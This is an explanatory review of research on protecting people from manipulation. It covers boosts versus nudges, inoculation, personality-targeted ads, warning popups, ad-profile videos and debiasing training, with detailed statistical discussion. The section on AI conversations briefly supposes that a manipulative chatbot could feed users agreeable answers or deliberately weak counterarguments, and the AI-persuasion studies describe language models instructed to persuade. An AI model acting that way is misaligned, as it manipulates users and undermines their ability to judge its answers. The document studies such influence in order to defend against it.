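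How the lesson is taught matters too. In a trial with chronic pain patients, some explored the risks of opioids in an interactive simulation, while others read a summary of the facts. Herzog and Hertwig report that nine months later, those who had used the simulation were more likely to have reduced or stopped their opioid use. Perhaps a practice page with a fake clock would teach travellers more than a written explanation of how such clocks work.

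Boosts that people build into their surroundings can also work. The app *one sec* makes users wait a few seconds before it opens an app they want to use less. After six weeks, users opened those apps 57% less often and said they were more satisfied with their social media use. Herzog and Hertwig count this self-nudging as a boost because people choose and adjust the delay themselves. But it would pass the removal test only if people kept the new habit after deleting *one sec*.

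Few experiments have compared boosts with nudges directly. Herzog and Hertwig cite five such comparisons and five studies of long-term effects, and only two studies appear in both groups. One of these took place in hospital wards, where a boost that taught nurses about infection risks improved their hand hygiene. Herzog and Hertwig say that most research on boosts has shown what is possible in the laboratory, and that there is little evidence from everyday life. Comparing the published successes of boosts with the corrected average for nudges would therefore be unfair to nudges.

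Another comparison, by Sanchayan Banerjee and colleagues, tested ways to encourage sustainable food orders from an imaginary delivery service. The most effective was a *nudge plus*, which adds a moment of reflection to a nudge. People first decided whether to pledge to eat more sustainably and then saw the greenest meal as the default. The experiment measured intentions rather than real meals, so it provides little evidence about whether the effect lasts.

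A protective extension could combine the two approaches in the same way by asking the traveller at the start of a search whether she wants to decide without time pressure, and hiding the clocks if she does. She would then know what the extension was doing and why. In *Moving from nudging to boosting*, Hertwig and colleagues argue that interventions that bypass people's agency risk fading or provoking a backlash. A nudge plus should reduce that risk, but there is too little research comparing how long the effects last to estimate by how much.

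### Nudges that people know about

A disclosure rule may not be enough to protect people from nudges, because nudges can work even when people know about them. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked participants to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they were too ill to speak for themselves. The form had a default answer, and the researchers told participants about the default either before they chose or afterwards, with a chance to revise. The default still influenced their choices.

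Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* They set a default donation to climate protection in a laboratory experiment. The default remained effective whether participants learned that it might influence them, learned its purpose, or learned both.

These findings imply that a nudge can work even when people know about it. A pension provider, for example, can tell employees that it has enrolled them automatically, explain why, and still expect most to stay.

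The same findings suggest that disclosure may not stop manipulation. A shop could write "we have ticked this box because most customers leave it ticked" and still keep much of the extra income the ticked box brings in. It could even cite the notice as proof that customers had made an informed choice. Similarly, targeted political ads kept their advantage despite the warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested.

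Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff offer part of an explanation. People may recognise a default without understanding how it changes their behaviour, especially if the effect is unexpected. Some may also knowingly accept the default because they have no strong preference or take it as advice, in which case their unchanged choice is not a failure to resist it.

Both experiments used defaults whose purposes many participants could approve of, so the results may not apply to false clocks. The content of the disclosure probably matters too. A traveller who is told "This clock may influence you" still has the same reason to hurry, so a disclosure rule for manipulative designs would need to require stating the fact that removes that reason, such as that the clock restarts.

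### Inoculation as a boost

Inoculation is the boost that deals most directly with manipulation. Herzog and Hertwig describe short videos by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues that explain five manipulation techniques, including emotional language, scapegoating and false dichotomies, which present two options as the only ones. The videos made people better at recognising manipulation and at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content. They worked in controlled experiments and on YouTube.

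A common worry is that such training makes people suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates suspicion from skill:

sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of manipulative messages a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest messages she flags. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. Suppose that before a course, someone flags 60% of manipulative messages and 30% of honest ones, for a sensitivity of about 0.8. If she flags 80% and 53% afterward, she catches more manipulation, but her sensitivity stays at about 0.8. If she instead flags 75% and still only 30%, her sensitivity rises to about 1.2, which means she has learned to tell the messages apart better.

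Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 33 experiments in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*. They found that inoculation helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. However, the experiments concern news rather than sales tactics or conversations.

Recognising a manipulation technique is different from judging whether a claim is true. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. In five studies with about 7,300 people, they used true and false headlines and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. Inoculation helped participants spot the manipulative wording but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. They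 improved at that only when the researchers added a prompt to think about accuracy, and the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines.

The results make sense because emotional language does not reliably show whether a story is true. In some inoculation experiments, only the unreliable messages use the manipulative trick, so people can do well just by spotting it, but real headlines do not always follow that pattern.

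Hotel pages have the same problem, since a message that few rooms are left can be true. A traveller who has learned to spot pressure tactics also needs a prompt such as "How could I check this?" Without one, the training could make her better at spotting pressure but no better at choosing a room.

Herzog and Hertwig also count a short personality questionnaire as a boost, because it helps people recognise ads aimed at their own personality. They see boosting as part of a longer tradition of training people to avoid biases. Both the questionnaire and this kind of training give people information or practice that a general video does not.

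### Unequal ability to use boosts

A boost helps only people who can understand it and want to use it. Herzog and Hertwig warn that boosts may therefore favour people who are already better educated or better off. This is less of a problem for easier skills, such as reloading a page, than for harder ones, such as calculating with probabilities.

People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade in Jones and colleagues' experiments. They may also be more willing to take a course on manipulation, in which case a voluntary course would mostly reach the people who need it least.

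Nudges can also affect people unequally. Leaving a default takes knowledge and effort, so people who know less or can spare less effort are more likely to stay with an option that doesn't suit them. An automatic counter-nudge could protect these people better than a lesson. But they would also be the most dependent on its maker, because they would be the least likely to notice if it began to serve someone else's interests.

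### Boosts for conversations with AI

Chatbots add another difficulty because their influence can build up over many conversations. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) propose boosts for this setting. They use *drift* to mean a gradual, often unnoticed change in someone's beliefs or habits. For example, a user might ask narrower and narrower questions, receive agreeable answers and grow more confident without learning anything new.

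The proposed boosts train *metacognition*, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. They apply at four moments:

| Moment | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Before a conversation | Decides whether the AI is a tool or an adviser, and plans to consult an independent source if the decision has real consequences |
| When an answer feels convincing | Asks for the strongest counterargument or a different format |
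| When she keeps rephrasing the same question | Treats this as a cue to stop or to ask for alternatives |
| Before acting on the answer | Checks it independently and waits if the stakes are high |

Many of these are if-then plans. Herzog and Hertwig recommend such plans more generally to get people to use a skill outside the lesson. A traveller's plan could be "If I see a clock, I reload the page before I pay". The plan ties the skill to something visible, so she does not have to notice that she feels rushed.

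This advantage is especially important for drift, which users probably don't notice while it happens, as Lopez-Lopez and colleagues argue. A user can more easily notice that she has asked the same question three times than that her views have shifted, so "Stop if your views have shifted" would be a poor rule.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues offer these ideas as a framework for research, so experiments still have to show whether people follow the rules and whether the rules prevent harm. Some of the rules also rely on the AI itself. If a user asks a manipulative chatbot for the strongest counterargument, it can supply a weak one, which would leave the user more confident than before. Checking an independent source avoids this problem but takes more time.

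A chatbot company could build the rules into its product, for example by showing a reminder after repeated questions. But a company that earned more from longer conversations would have the same motive to hold back as the policymaker in Hertwig and Ryall's model. Users can follow most of the rules without the company's help, and they require no record of anyone's biases.

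## Personality questionnaires and warning popups against targeted advertising

An advertiser who writes one ad for introverts and another for extraverts relies on readers not noticing which version they got. Researchers have tried to help readers notice by teaching them about their own personality beforehand or by having software attach a warning to the ad. A short questionnaire made people much better at recognising ads aimed at them, while a popup that pointed out such ads hardly changed how persuasive people found the ads.

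### Recognising an ad aimed at oneself

*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) tested the questionnaire in two online experiments. The experiments used ten ads from the beauty campaign that Matz and colleagues had run on Facebook. Five appealed to extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five to introverts, with slogans such as "Beauty isn't always about being on show".

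The first experiment had 284 participants, all women aged 18 to 40 living in the UK, like the audience of the original campaign. About half answered eight questions about extraversion. They then saw a screen with their result, such as "You are introverted", and the number of people out of 100 who were less introverted than they were. A short definition of extraversion appeared below, and they had to stay on the screen for a minute. The other women went through the same steps with a questionnaire about how readily they use technology. Everyone then looked at the ads one by one and answered "Do you think this ad is targeted at you?" for each.

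Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues counted a woman as an extravert if she scored above the 50th percentile for extraversion. An extravert was right if she answered yes to an ad for extraverts or no to an ad for introverts. Women who took the technology questionnaire were right 64% of the time, and those who took the extraversion questionnaire were right 90% of the time.

Suspicion alone can't explain the gain, because half the ads were for the other type, and a woman who answered yes to every ad would have scored 50%. If wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers were equally common, sensitivity (the measure of skill used earlier for inoculation) rose from about 0.7 to 2.6.

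However, the feedback may also have given away some of the answers, because the researchers scored each woman against the same percentile they had just shown her. Someone at the 55th percentile who thinks of herself as quiet would get most ads "wrong" without feedback. After reading "You are extraverted", she would know which ads to pick. The data fit this explanation, since moderately extraverted women did poorly without feedback and had the most to gain from it.

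The cut-off is also slightly arbitrary. It came from a large North American sample, and the British women were somewhat more introverted. In a supplement, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues compared the women with each other instead. This reclassified 73 of the 422 women in the comparison groups of both experiments from introverts to extraverts, but 54 of the 73 then looked less accurate than before. The women's view of themselves evidently agreed better with the North American norm.

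An advertiser doesn't have the questionnaire score and has to guess it from online activity. Suppose its guess about whether a woman is an extravert is right 63% of the time, the rate implied by Chiron's trait scores. Suppose also that she recognises 90% of ads that suit her true type as targeted, and 10% of ads that suit the opposite type. She will then recognise (0.63 × 0.9) + (0.37 × 0.1), or about 60%, of the ads that the advertiser aimed at her. This is less worrying than it sounds, because most of the ads she misses will be based on a wrong guess and probably influence her less.

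### Why a description was not enough

The feedback screen named the trait that advertisers were using and gave the women their results, after questions that had made them think about themselves. In the second experiment, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues withheld the results to test the effects of naming the trait and prompting self-reflection. They divided 544 women into four groups, none of which received feedback before seeing the ads.

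| Before seeing the ads | About extraversion | About technology |
|---|---|---|
| Read a description of the trait | 72% correct | 70% correct |
| Read the description and answered the questionnaire | 83% correct | 67% correct |

The description alone made no real difference. Knowing that advertisers distinguish introverts from extraverts doesn't help much unless a person also works out which she is, and the questionnaire apparently prompted women to do that. It helped more than the description by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2 to 20. Moderately extraverted women seemed to need to be told their result as well, since the questionnaire alone didn't help them.

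If the questions work without a verdict, nobody has to calculate or store a score. That is good for privacy because no bias profile is created. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues point out that a printed checklist could serve the same purpose without any platform's cooperation. But it would have to cover every trait that advertisers use, and each new trait would take the user more time.

The result is less encouraging about the pages where platforms describe the data they hold about a user. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues call such descriptions "nominal transparency" and doubt that they alone will help people understand how an ad is designed to influence them.

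Detection was also easier in the experiments than in everyday life, because the researchers told the women that the ads were aimed at different personality types and asked about each one. Someone scrolling through a feed gets no such prompt, and most of the ads she sees probably have nothing to do with her personality. The women also saw the ads within minutes of answering the questions, so the experiments don't show how long the skill lasts. They covered only one trait, one kind of product and one group of women. Most importantly for a defence, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether women who recognised a targeted ad were less inclined to buy the product.

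### A detector that works without the user's help

People who fill in a personality questionnaire still have to spot targeted ads themselves. In *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tried to automate this by estimating, from a text's wording alone, what kind of personality it appeals to.

The researchers used Reddit forums where people post short stories and others comment on them, which makes it easy to separate what someone reads from what they write. First, 1,105 users filled in a personality questionnaire, and the researchers trained a language model to predict their scores from their comments. For users who were not in the training data, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.33 on average and 0.39 for openness.

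Simchon and colleagues then used this model to estimate the personalities of 10,050 other users. For each user, they picked one story the user had commented on favourably. They then trained another model to predict the user's estimated personality from the story. The resulting detector can score any text for openness or another trait, based on who tends to enjoy similar writing.

The detector's predictions correlated weakly with the estimated personalities (0.13) and even more weakly with the original volunteers' questionnaire scores (0.05). The correlation for openness was higher than for most traits, at 0.10. By the formula used earlier for Chiron, this means that a story with an above-average openness score will have a reader of above-average openness about 53% of the time.

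In *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, a set of slides about this research, Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues defend such small correlations by comparing them with the effect of ibuprofen on pain, which is 0.14. They accept that a correlation of 0.1 is negligible for a single event but argue that it matters at scale. An advertiser with a million readers operates at that scale, but a warning concerns one reader and one ad, so by their own account the correlation is of little use for warnings.

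The detector did better when checked against human judges. Simchon and colleagues used it to score more than 1,500 political ads that ran on Facebook in the UK for openness, then chose 20 with very high scores and 20 with very low ones. Fifty people who read these ads also judged the high-scoring ones to be higher in openness. So at the extremes, the detector seems to pick up a real quality of the writing, though this quality doesn't predict well who will like an ad.

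The detector relies mostly on style, such as pronouns and other small words, and less on subject matter. This helps explain how a model trained on amateur fiction can be applied to political ads. It also makes the scores hard to explain to users, who are unlikely to learn much from being told which pronouns affected a score.

Simchon and colleagues propose putting their models into a browser extension that gradually learns a user's personality. The extension would score each political ad and show a warning when the score is close to the user's own. But a close match does not prove that anyone aimed the ad at the user, as Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that out of every 100 ads, the extension warns a very open user about the 30 with the highest openness scores. If 10 of the 100 are aimed at people like her, and all 10 are among those 30, then 20 of the 30 warnings will be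 false alarms.

### Three tests of a popup

Carrella and colleagues tested the kind of warning such an extension might show. In three studies, they selected people from the top or bottom 30% in openness and used the detector to find political ads that did or did not suit them. Each participant saw 15 ads in random order. Five were untargeted, five were targeted, and five were targeted and covered by a popup until the participant closed it. The ads looked like Facebook posts but had no pictures or advertiser names.

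In the final version, the popup read, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you," followed by a statement that such content was probably the result of psychological microtargeting. The warning was true in this experiment because the researchers had chosen the ads to suit the participant. The popup was therefore more likely to work than it would be in a real browser, where people could learn from frequent false alarms to close it unread.

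In Study 1, the popup included a short explanation of microtargeting. For Study 2a, Carrella and colleagues moved this explanation to the instructions, presented the popup as coming from a browser extension, and added a question to check that participants had understood. They also dropped ads for government advice, such as COVID-19 measures, so that nobody would be warned about sound medical recommendations. Study 2b repeated this version with people who had never taken part in the team's research on microtargeting.

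Participants rated each ad from 1 to 5 on statements such as "Overall, I like this ad". The table shows the average ratings.

| Study | People | Untargeted | Targeted | Targeted with popup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Targeted ads scored higher than untargeted ones in every study, and they kept most of this advantage when the popup appeared. The popup lowered ratings slightly each time, but only the drop in Study 2b was statistically significant.

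### When a significant effect counts as negligible

Carrella and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the popup had no meaningful effect in any of the studies, including 2b. A significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and with enough data even a tiny difference can be significant. After adjusting for how well each ad suited each person, they estimated the drop in Study 2b at 0.063 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.001 to 0.126, which only just excludes zero.

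Carrella and colleagues used an *equivalence test* to judge whether the drop was large enough to matter. This test requires choosing a range of effects too small to be of practical interest. If the whole confidence interval lies inside that range, the effect counts as negligible. They used their software's default range, a tenth of a standard deviation (0.126 points) in either direction. Equivalence tests normally use a 90% interval, which in Study 2b ran from 0.011 to 0.115 points. This interval excludes zero and lies inside the range, so the popup's effect was probably real but smaller than the chosen limit.

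The 0.1-point limit for a negligible effect is large, though, compared with the advantage of targeting. In the same statistical model, the estimated advantage was 0.215 points in Study 1, 0.149 in Study 2a and 0.171 in Study 2b. A popup that lowered ratings by 0.1 points could therefore count as negligible while removing more than half of the advantage in Study 2b. The actual drops were 12%, 22% and 37% of the advantage in the three studies. In an average weighted toward the more precise studies, the popup removed about 0.04 of 0.18 points, or roughly a quarter, with a margin of error from almost nothing to nearly half.

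The studies show clearly that the popup failed to eliminate the advantage of targeted ads, but they are weaker evidence that it had no effect. The researchers had not planned the equivalence tests in advance, and the popup's effect looks negligible partly because the effect of targeting was small.

The small drop in ratings may have come from irritation at the popup rather than resistance to targeting. Carrella and colleagues never showed the popup over an untargeted ad, so they couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. If irritation was the cause, the popup would have lowered the ratings of honest ads just as much.

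### Why the popup did so little

Carrella and colleagues offer several explanations, one of which is that they measured persuasiveness by asking people to rate it. Someone may agree that an ad suits her and still decide to ignore it, so the popup could have protected her without changing her rating. The researchers suggest that the popup might reduce clicking or sharing instead.

There is some evidence that ratings predict an ad's later effects. Carrella and colleagues cite an experiment in which vaping-prevention ads that people had rated as more persuasive later made them less susceptible to vaping. But those ads came without warnings, and a warning might weaken the link between what people say about an ad and what they do. Still, the popup studies included the statement "I would click on this link after seeing the ad", which people who had decided to ignore flagged ads should have rated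 lower. An experiment that recorded real clicks or donations would show whether ratings match behavior when ads carry warnings.

Another explanation is that the studies were too open about the targeting. The instructions made clear that the researchers had matched the ads to participants' own answers in earlier surveys. People object more strongly when a company infers their traits from their behaviour or follows them across websites, and ads lose some of their effect when people find this out. A popup that exposed covert profiling might therefore do better. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require varying the source of the data, which these studies kept constant.

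Participants may also have read the warning as a recommendation, because "tailored to appeal to you" is close to what online shops write above products they are promoting. This was probably not the main reaction, since it should have raised the ratings, which fell slightly in all three studies. Some participants may still have read the warning this way, offsetting the doubts of others.

A simpler possibility is that the popup gave people no reason to change their minds. One ad in the team's earlier research called for vaccines to be available to everyone, and a reader who agrees with that is not wrong just because the wording suits her personality.

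### Warnings about the source and warnings about the content

Experiments on AI persuasion offer some support for this idea. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels that identified a policy message as written by AI. Of the participants who saw this label, 94.6% believed it, but the group's support for the policy still changed about as much as that of participants who saw no label. The label gave them no information about the quality of the message's arguments.

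In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used a warning about the arguments themselves. Before a conversation with a language model, some participants read that these models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The model then argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was close to neutral.

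Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some people also learned which position the model would argue for, but this gave no clear additional protection.

The studies differ in too many ways to show that the wording of the warnings explains the contrast with the popup. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes before and after a conversation, whereas Carrella and colleagues collected ratings of short ads. The language models also did not use personality. A fair comparison would test both warnings on the same ads.

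Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion in general, so it might also make people equally resistant to a model that was giving them accurate and useful information. They did not test this, but they did ask about trust in generative AI as a whole, which fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale, a change that could be due to chance.

### Noticing and resisting in the same experiment

The questionnaire and popup studies measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured how well people detected targeted ads and left resistance to those ads for future research. Carrella and colleagues used popups to tell participants that an ad was targeted, then measured something closer to resistance. A notice on the ad itself can also help with detection. In *Shielding citizens?*, an experiment with 1,331 people, two of the notices that lawmakers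 have proposed for political ads made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them.

A very large improvement in detecting targeted ads could produce only a small improvement in resisting them. As a rough calculation, suppose that recognising a targeted ad removes a quarter of its advantage, as the popup did on average. If people recognise 64% of such ads, they remove 16% of the total advantage. If a questionnaire raises recognition to 90%, they remove about 22%.

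The assumption behind this calculation could be wrong, because people may well resist an ad more when they notice for themselves that it plays on their shyness than when they read this in a popup. Carrella and colleagues recommend a study that combines popups with boosting, but no such trial seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

A useful trial would randomly assign people to the questionnaire, the popup, both or neither. Everyone would see targeted and untargeted ads, and in the popup groups some ads of each kind would carry a popup. This would let researchers measure false alarms and distinguish resistance to targeting from irritation at the popup. The trial would ask only some participants which ads were aimed at them, because the question itself puts people on guard, and would simply record what the others did. The outcome should be a real choice, such as a click, a purchase or a donation.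 Some participants should see the ads weeks after the questionnaire.

The trial would also have to be large. Carrella and colleagues calculated that each of their studies could reliably detect a 5% drop in ratings, or about 0.14 points. That is most of the advantage of targeting, so the studies could easily have missed a popup that removed only a quarter of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.04 points, a study like 2b would need around 3,300 people, about five times as many as it had. Showing that the questionnaire makes the popup work better would take even more people.

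### Showing people their own ad profile

Users can also defend themselves before they see an ad, by changing what advertisers are allowed to use. In *I Know I'm Being Observed*, Smith, Carson and colleagues (2024) tested whether a video could persuade people to do this on Facebook. They recruited 127 people at an American university, most aged 18 to 24, and assigned each person one of three videos lasting four to five minutes.

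One video explained how Facebook sorts its users for advertisers, described how this could harm a student and showed how to change the settings. A second video added the viewer's own advertising profile. A browser extension collected the interests Facebook had assigned to the participant, and software inserted the political and religious ones into the video. A comparison group watched a film about Antarctica. All participants then visited their own advertising settings, with help if necessary, so the comparison group had the same opportunity to change them.

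Compared with that group, people who saw the general video had 3.6 times the odds of changing a setting over the following ten weeks, and those who saw their own profile had 6.46 times the odds. If 20% of the comparison group changed a setting, for example, about 47% of those who saw the general video and 62% of those who saw their own profile would have done so. The difference between the two videos could be due to chance, because only 39 people saw their own profile.

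The videos did seem to lead to different kinds of changes. People who saw the general video were more likely than the comparison group to opt out of ads on sensitive topics such as alcohol. Smith and colleagues consider this fairly superficial, because it limits which ads people see but not how advertisers use their data. People who saw their own profile were more likely to delete interests from it, or to stop advertisers from using details such as their employer or relationship status. As with the questionnaire, information about themselves led people to do something that a general description did not.

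Half of the people who changed settings after seeing their own profile did so only after leaving the laboratory, so they were probably not just trying to please the researchers. Weekly reactions to posts, such as likes, also fell by 35% among people who saw their own profile and by 28% among those who saw the general video, compared with the group that watched the film. Whether this helped or harmed people depends on what they had been getting out of Facebook.

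Only 89 of the experiment's 127 participants completed the ten-week survey, nearly all of them were young, and Meta, which owns Facebook, paid for part of the research. Smith and colleagues did not measure whether the ads participants saw afterwards influenced them less. A user who deletes an interest may still see equally persuasive ads based on something else.

The video was also targeted persuasion. Smith and colleagues tried three versions on 11 students before the experiment. A real case of sex discrimination in job advertising persuaded few of them. A hypothetical story about a student who misses out on job ads, possibly because of their own university's religious affiliation, worked best. The researchers used it openly, and participants seem to have understood that it was an example. But the researchers had picked a fear that suited their audience, as a microtargeted campaign does.

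Personalising the video required private data, so the extension sent each participant's login session to a server at the researchers' institution, which collected the profile and then deleted the session. Smith and colleagues suggest that software on the user's own computer could make the video instead, or that the platform could, since it already has the data. They add that platforms would benefit when users delete interests that don't apply to them, because advertisers could then choose their audiences more precisely.

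## Showing people a record of their own biased behaviour, and training them

A tool can show people a record of their own behaviour, such as which options they examined before a decision and which they ignored. In *Left, Right, and Gender*, Wall, Narechania and colleagues (2021) tested whether such a record makes people's decisions less biased. Seeing the record led people to browse more but did not clearly change what they chose. Training has had more success, particularly when it includes practice.

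### Measuring bias from a log of clicks

In the experiment, 50 people in the US state of Georgia chose a committee of ten from 180 fictitious politicians. The committee was to review public opinion on a state law banning abortion after six weeks. Each politician appeared as a point on a chart, and hovering over a point showed details such as party, gender, age and political views. The software logged every hover and click. In a second task, the same people picked ten films to represent a collection of 180.

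Wall and colleagues calculated two kinds of score from the log, both running from 0 (no bias) to 1 (high bias). The first compares the mix of politicians a person inspected with the mix in the data, separately for each attribute, such as party or gender. The second measures how unevenly the person spread their attention over individual politicians, so it rises if they keep returning to the same few.

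For example, 41% of the politicians were Democrats, so a user who picked ten at random would inspect about four Democrats. The chance of inspecting at least 70% Democrats by random picking is about 6% for ten politicians, but only about 1 in 5,000 for 40. A score based on how unlikely the mix is will therefore rise with the number of clicks as well as with the imbalance.

### What changed when people saw the record

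The live version of the record coloured each point a darker blue the more often the person had visited it. A side panel compared the person's mix with the mix in the data. The summary version made the same comparison after the person had chosen ten politicians. Everyone could then revise their choice. People in the comparison group, and those who had only the live version, saw the summary only after their decision was final.

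The researchers measured awareness by asking people viewing the summary whether their own pattern surprised them and how much they had focused on each attribute. The table gives the results for the political task.

| Record shown before the final choice | People | Awareness | Browsing | Final committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | Most often surprised about attributes they had focused on | Fewest hovers and fewest interactions overall | Party mix slightly closer to the data than in the other groups |
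| Summary | 14 | Less often surprised | More browsing and more changes at the revision stage | No clear improvement |
| Live | 11 | Less often surprised | More interactions, but used the side panel only about twice | No clear improvement |
| Live and summary | 12 | Less often surprised | More interactions and more changes, but used the side panel about once | No clear improvement |

People looked at more politicians and changed more of their choices, but their committees did not come closer to the mix in the data. In the film task, the difference in surprise was weaker and the summary did not lead to more revisions.

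The evidence on awareness is also weaker than the table suggests. The summary and comparison groups both answered the question about surprise when they first saw their records, so earlier feedback can't explain why the summary group was less surprised. With 11 to 14 people in each group, chance is a plausible explanation, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the final choices.

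In one result, contrary to the aim, people who saw the record had higher bias scores for party and gender than people who did not. Wall and colleagues speculate that the record made people more aware of their unintended biases but strengthened their deliberate preferences. The number of clicks may instead explain the difference. The people who saw no record also clicked least, and if the scores depend on the number of clicks, as in the example above, theirs would have been lower anyway.

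### When an imbalance is deliberate

Many participants knew that their choices were lopsided. One wanted a mostly female committee because they believed that only women could really comment on abortion. Another chose only Democrats on purpose. On average, about 55% of the politicians participants chose were women, compared with 32% in the data. Calling this a bias assumes that a good committee should match the legislature, but the instructions did not include that standard.

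The choice of standard matters even for people who want to be fair. If someone inspects equal numbers of men and women, the panel will show her as paying too much attention to women. If she follows it, she will choose about three women for the committee instead of five. Wall and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that future measures could account for a user's prior beliefs.

The record was most useful when it revealed a plain mistake that the person could correct. In one preliminary study, a participant had chosen ten Democrats. After looking at the record she realised, "I forgot I had only filtered by Democrats," and replaced four of them with Republicans.

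A browser extension that tracked hotel searches would face the same difficulty. Suppose 24 of the 30 rooms a traveller opened (80%) carried a low-stock message, compared with 40% of all rooms on the site. She may be reacting to scarcity, or she may want a room near the station, where hotels fill up early. Her clicks would look the same in both cases. The extension could ask her why she opened those rooms, or compare only rooms in the same area and price range.

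Wall and colleagues argue that wrongly telling someone she is biased does little more than hurt her pride, whereas missing a real bias lets errors through. This seems too optimistic for a tool that people use every day. A few wrong verdicts could make a user ignore later warnings, and could also persuade her to give up a preference she had good reasons for.

### The bias blind spot

People may also reject correct feedback. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself.

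Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, explain why people see bias more easily in others than in themselves. People are aware of an intuitive judgement, such as a feeling that nuclear power is unsafe, but not of the mental process that produced it, so they find no bias when they look inward. They judge other people by their behaviour, where bias is easier to see.

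This is a good argument for showing people a log of what they did, because the log gives them the kind of evidence they would use to judge somebody else. But they still know their own intentions, or think they do. A manager who sees that he opened mostly men's applications can tell himself that he was looking for experience. Nobody can tell from the log alone whether that was his real reason or one he thought of afterwards.

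Heerma van Voss and colleagues measured the blind spot in 71 analysts who had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment and in 118 master's students. Participants compared their own susceptibility to various biases with other people's on a scale from −6 to 6, where positive numbers meant they considered themselves less biased. Both groups averaged roughly 0.9 or more, before and after a short course on bias. The analysts' blind spot was no smaller than the students'.

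The blind spot was unrelated to how biased people actually were. Its correlation with confirmation bias, measured by how people chose to test a hypothesis, was below 0.1 in both groups. So a tool can't find out who needs feedback by asking people whether they are biased. Heerma van Voss and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that a larger blind spot makes debiasing training less effective, presumably because people who think the lesson is for others pay less attention to it.

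### Training with a game or a video

A course can address the blind spot by letting people make a mistake and then explaining it. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a computer game that did this with an instructional video. A research agency of the US intelligence services funded the work and chose the six biases it covered.

In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions on limited evidence. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases and the player learns how biased her decisions were. She then practises on new questions and gets immediate feedback. The second game uses the same format for three other biases. The games take about an hour. The videos take half an hour and give definitions, acted examples and advice, but no practice or personal feedback.

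The first experiment trained 243 people and the second 238. About 80% of them took another test online, after 8 weeks in the first experiment and 12 weeks in the second. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far bias fell from its level before training.

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, follow-up | Video, at once | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
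| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Assuming that others think as one does oneself (projection) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Judging probability by resemblance (representativeness) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

The game was clearly better for the first three biases and for projection. It was no better for anchoring, and its small advantage on representativeness had disappeared after 12 weeks. The anchoring figures are the least trustworthy, because answers to different questions in that test were only loosely related. At follow-up, overall bias scores were still 35% and 24% below their starting levels among people who played the games, and 20% and 19% below among those who watched the videos.

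The video taught people more about the biases than the game did. In the first experiment, scores on a test of recognising and naming biases rose from about 35 out of 100 to 69 after the video and 59 after the game. Yet people who had played the game gave less biased answers than those who had watched the video. Recognising a bias in a written example and avoiding it in one's own judgement seem to be partly separate skills.

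Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020) compared the second game and video with an untrained group. People who only took the tests improved by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 for those who watched the video and 2.00 for those who played the game, so practice clearly accounts for only a small part of the gain. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, which use a different standard deviation.

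### A decision that trainees did not connect with the training

People taking a test after a course on bias know what the test is about. *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether training had an effect when nothing reminded people of it. Business students at HEC Paris could sign up to play the first game as free training in managerial decisions. Different staff taught an unannounced case study in one of the students' regular courses.

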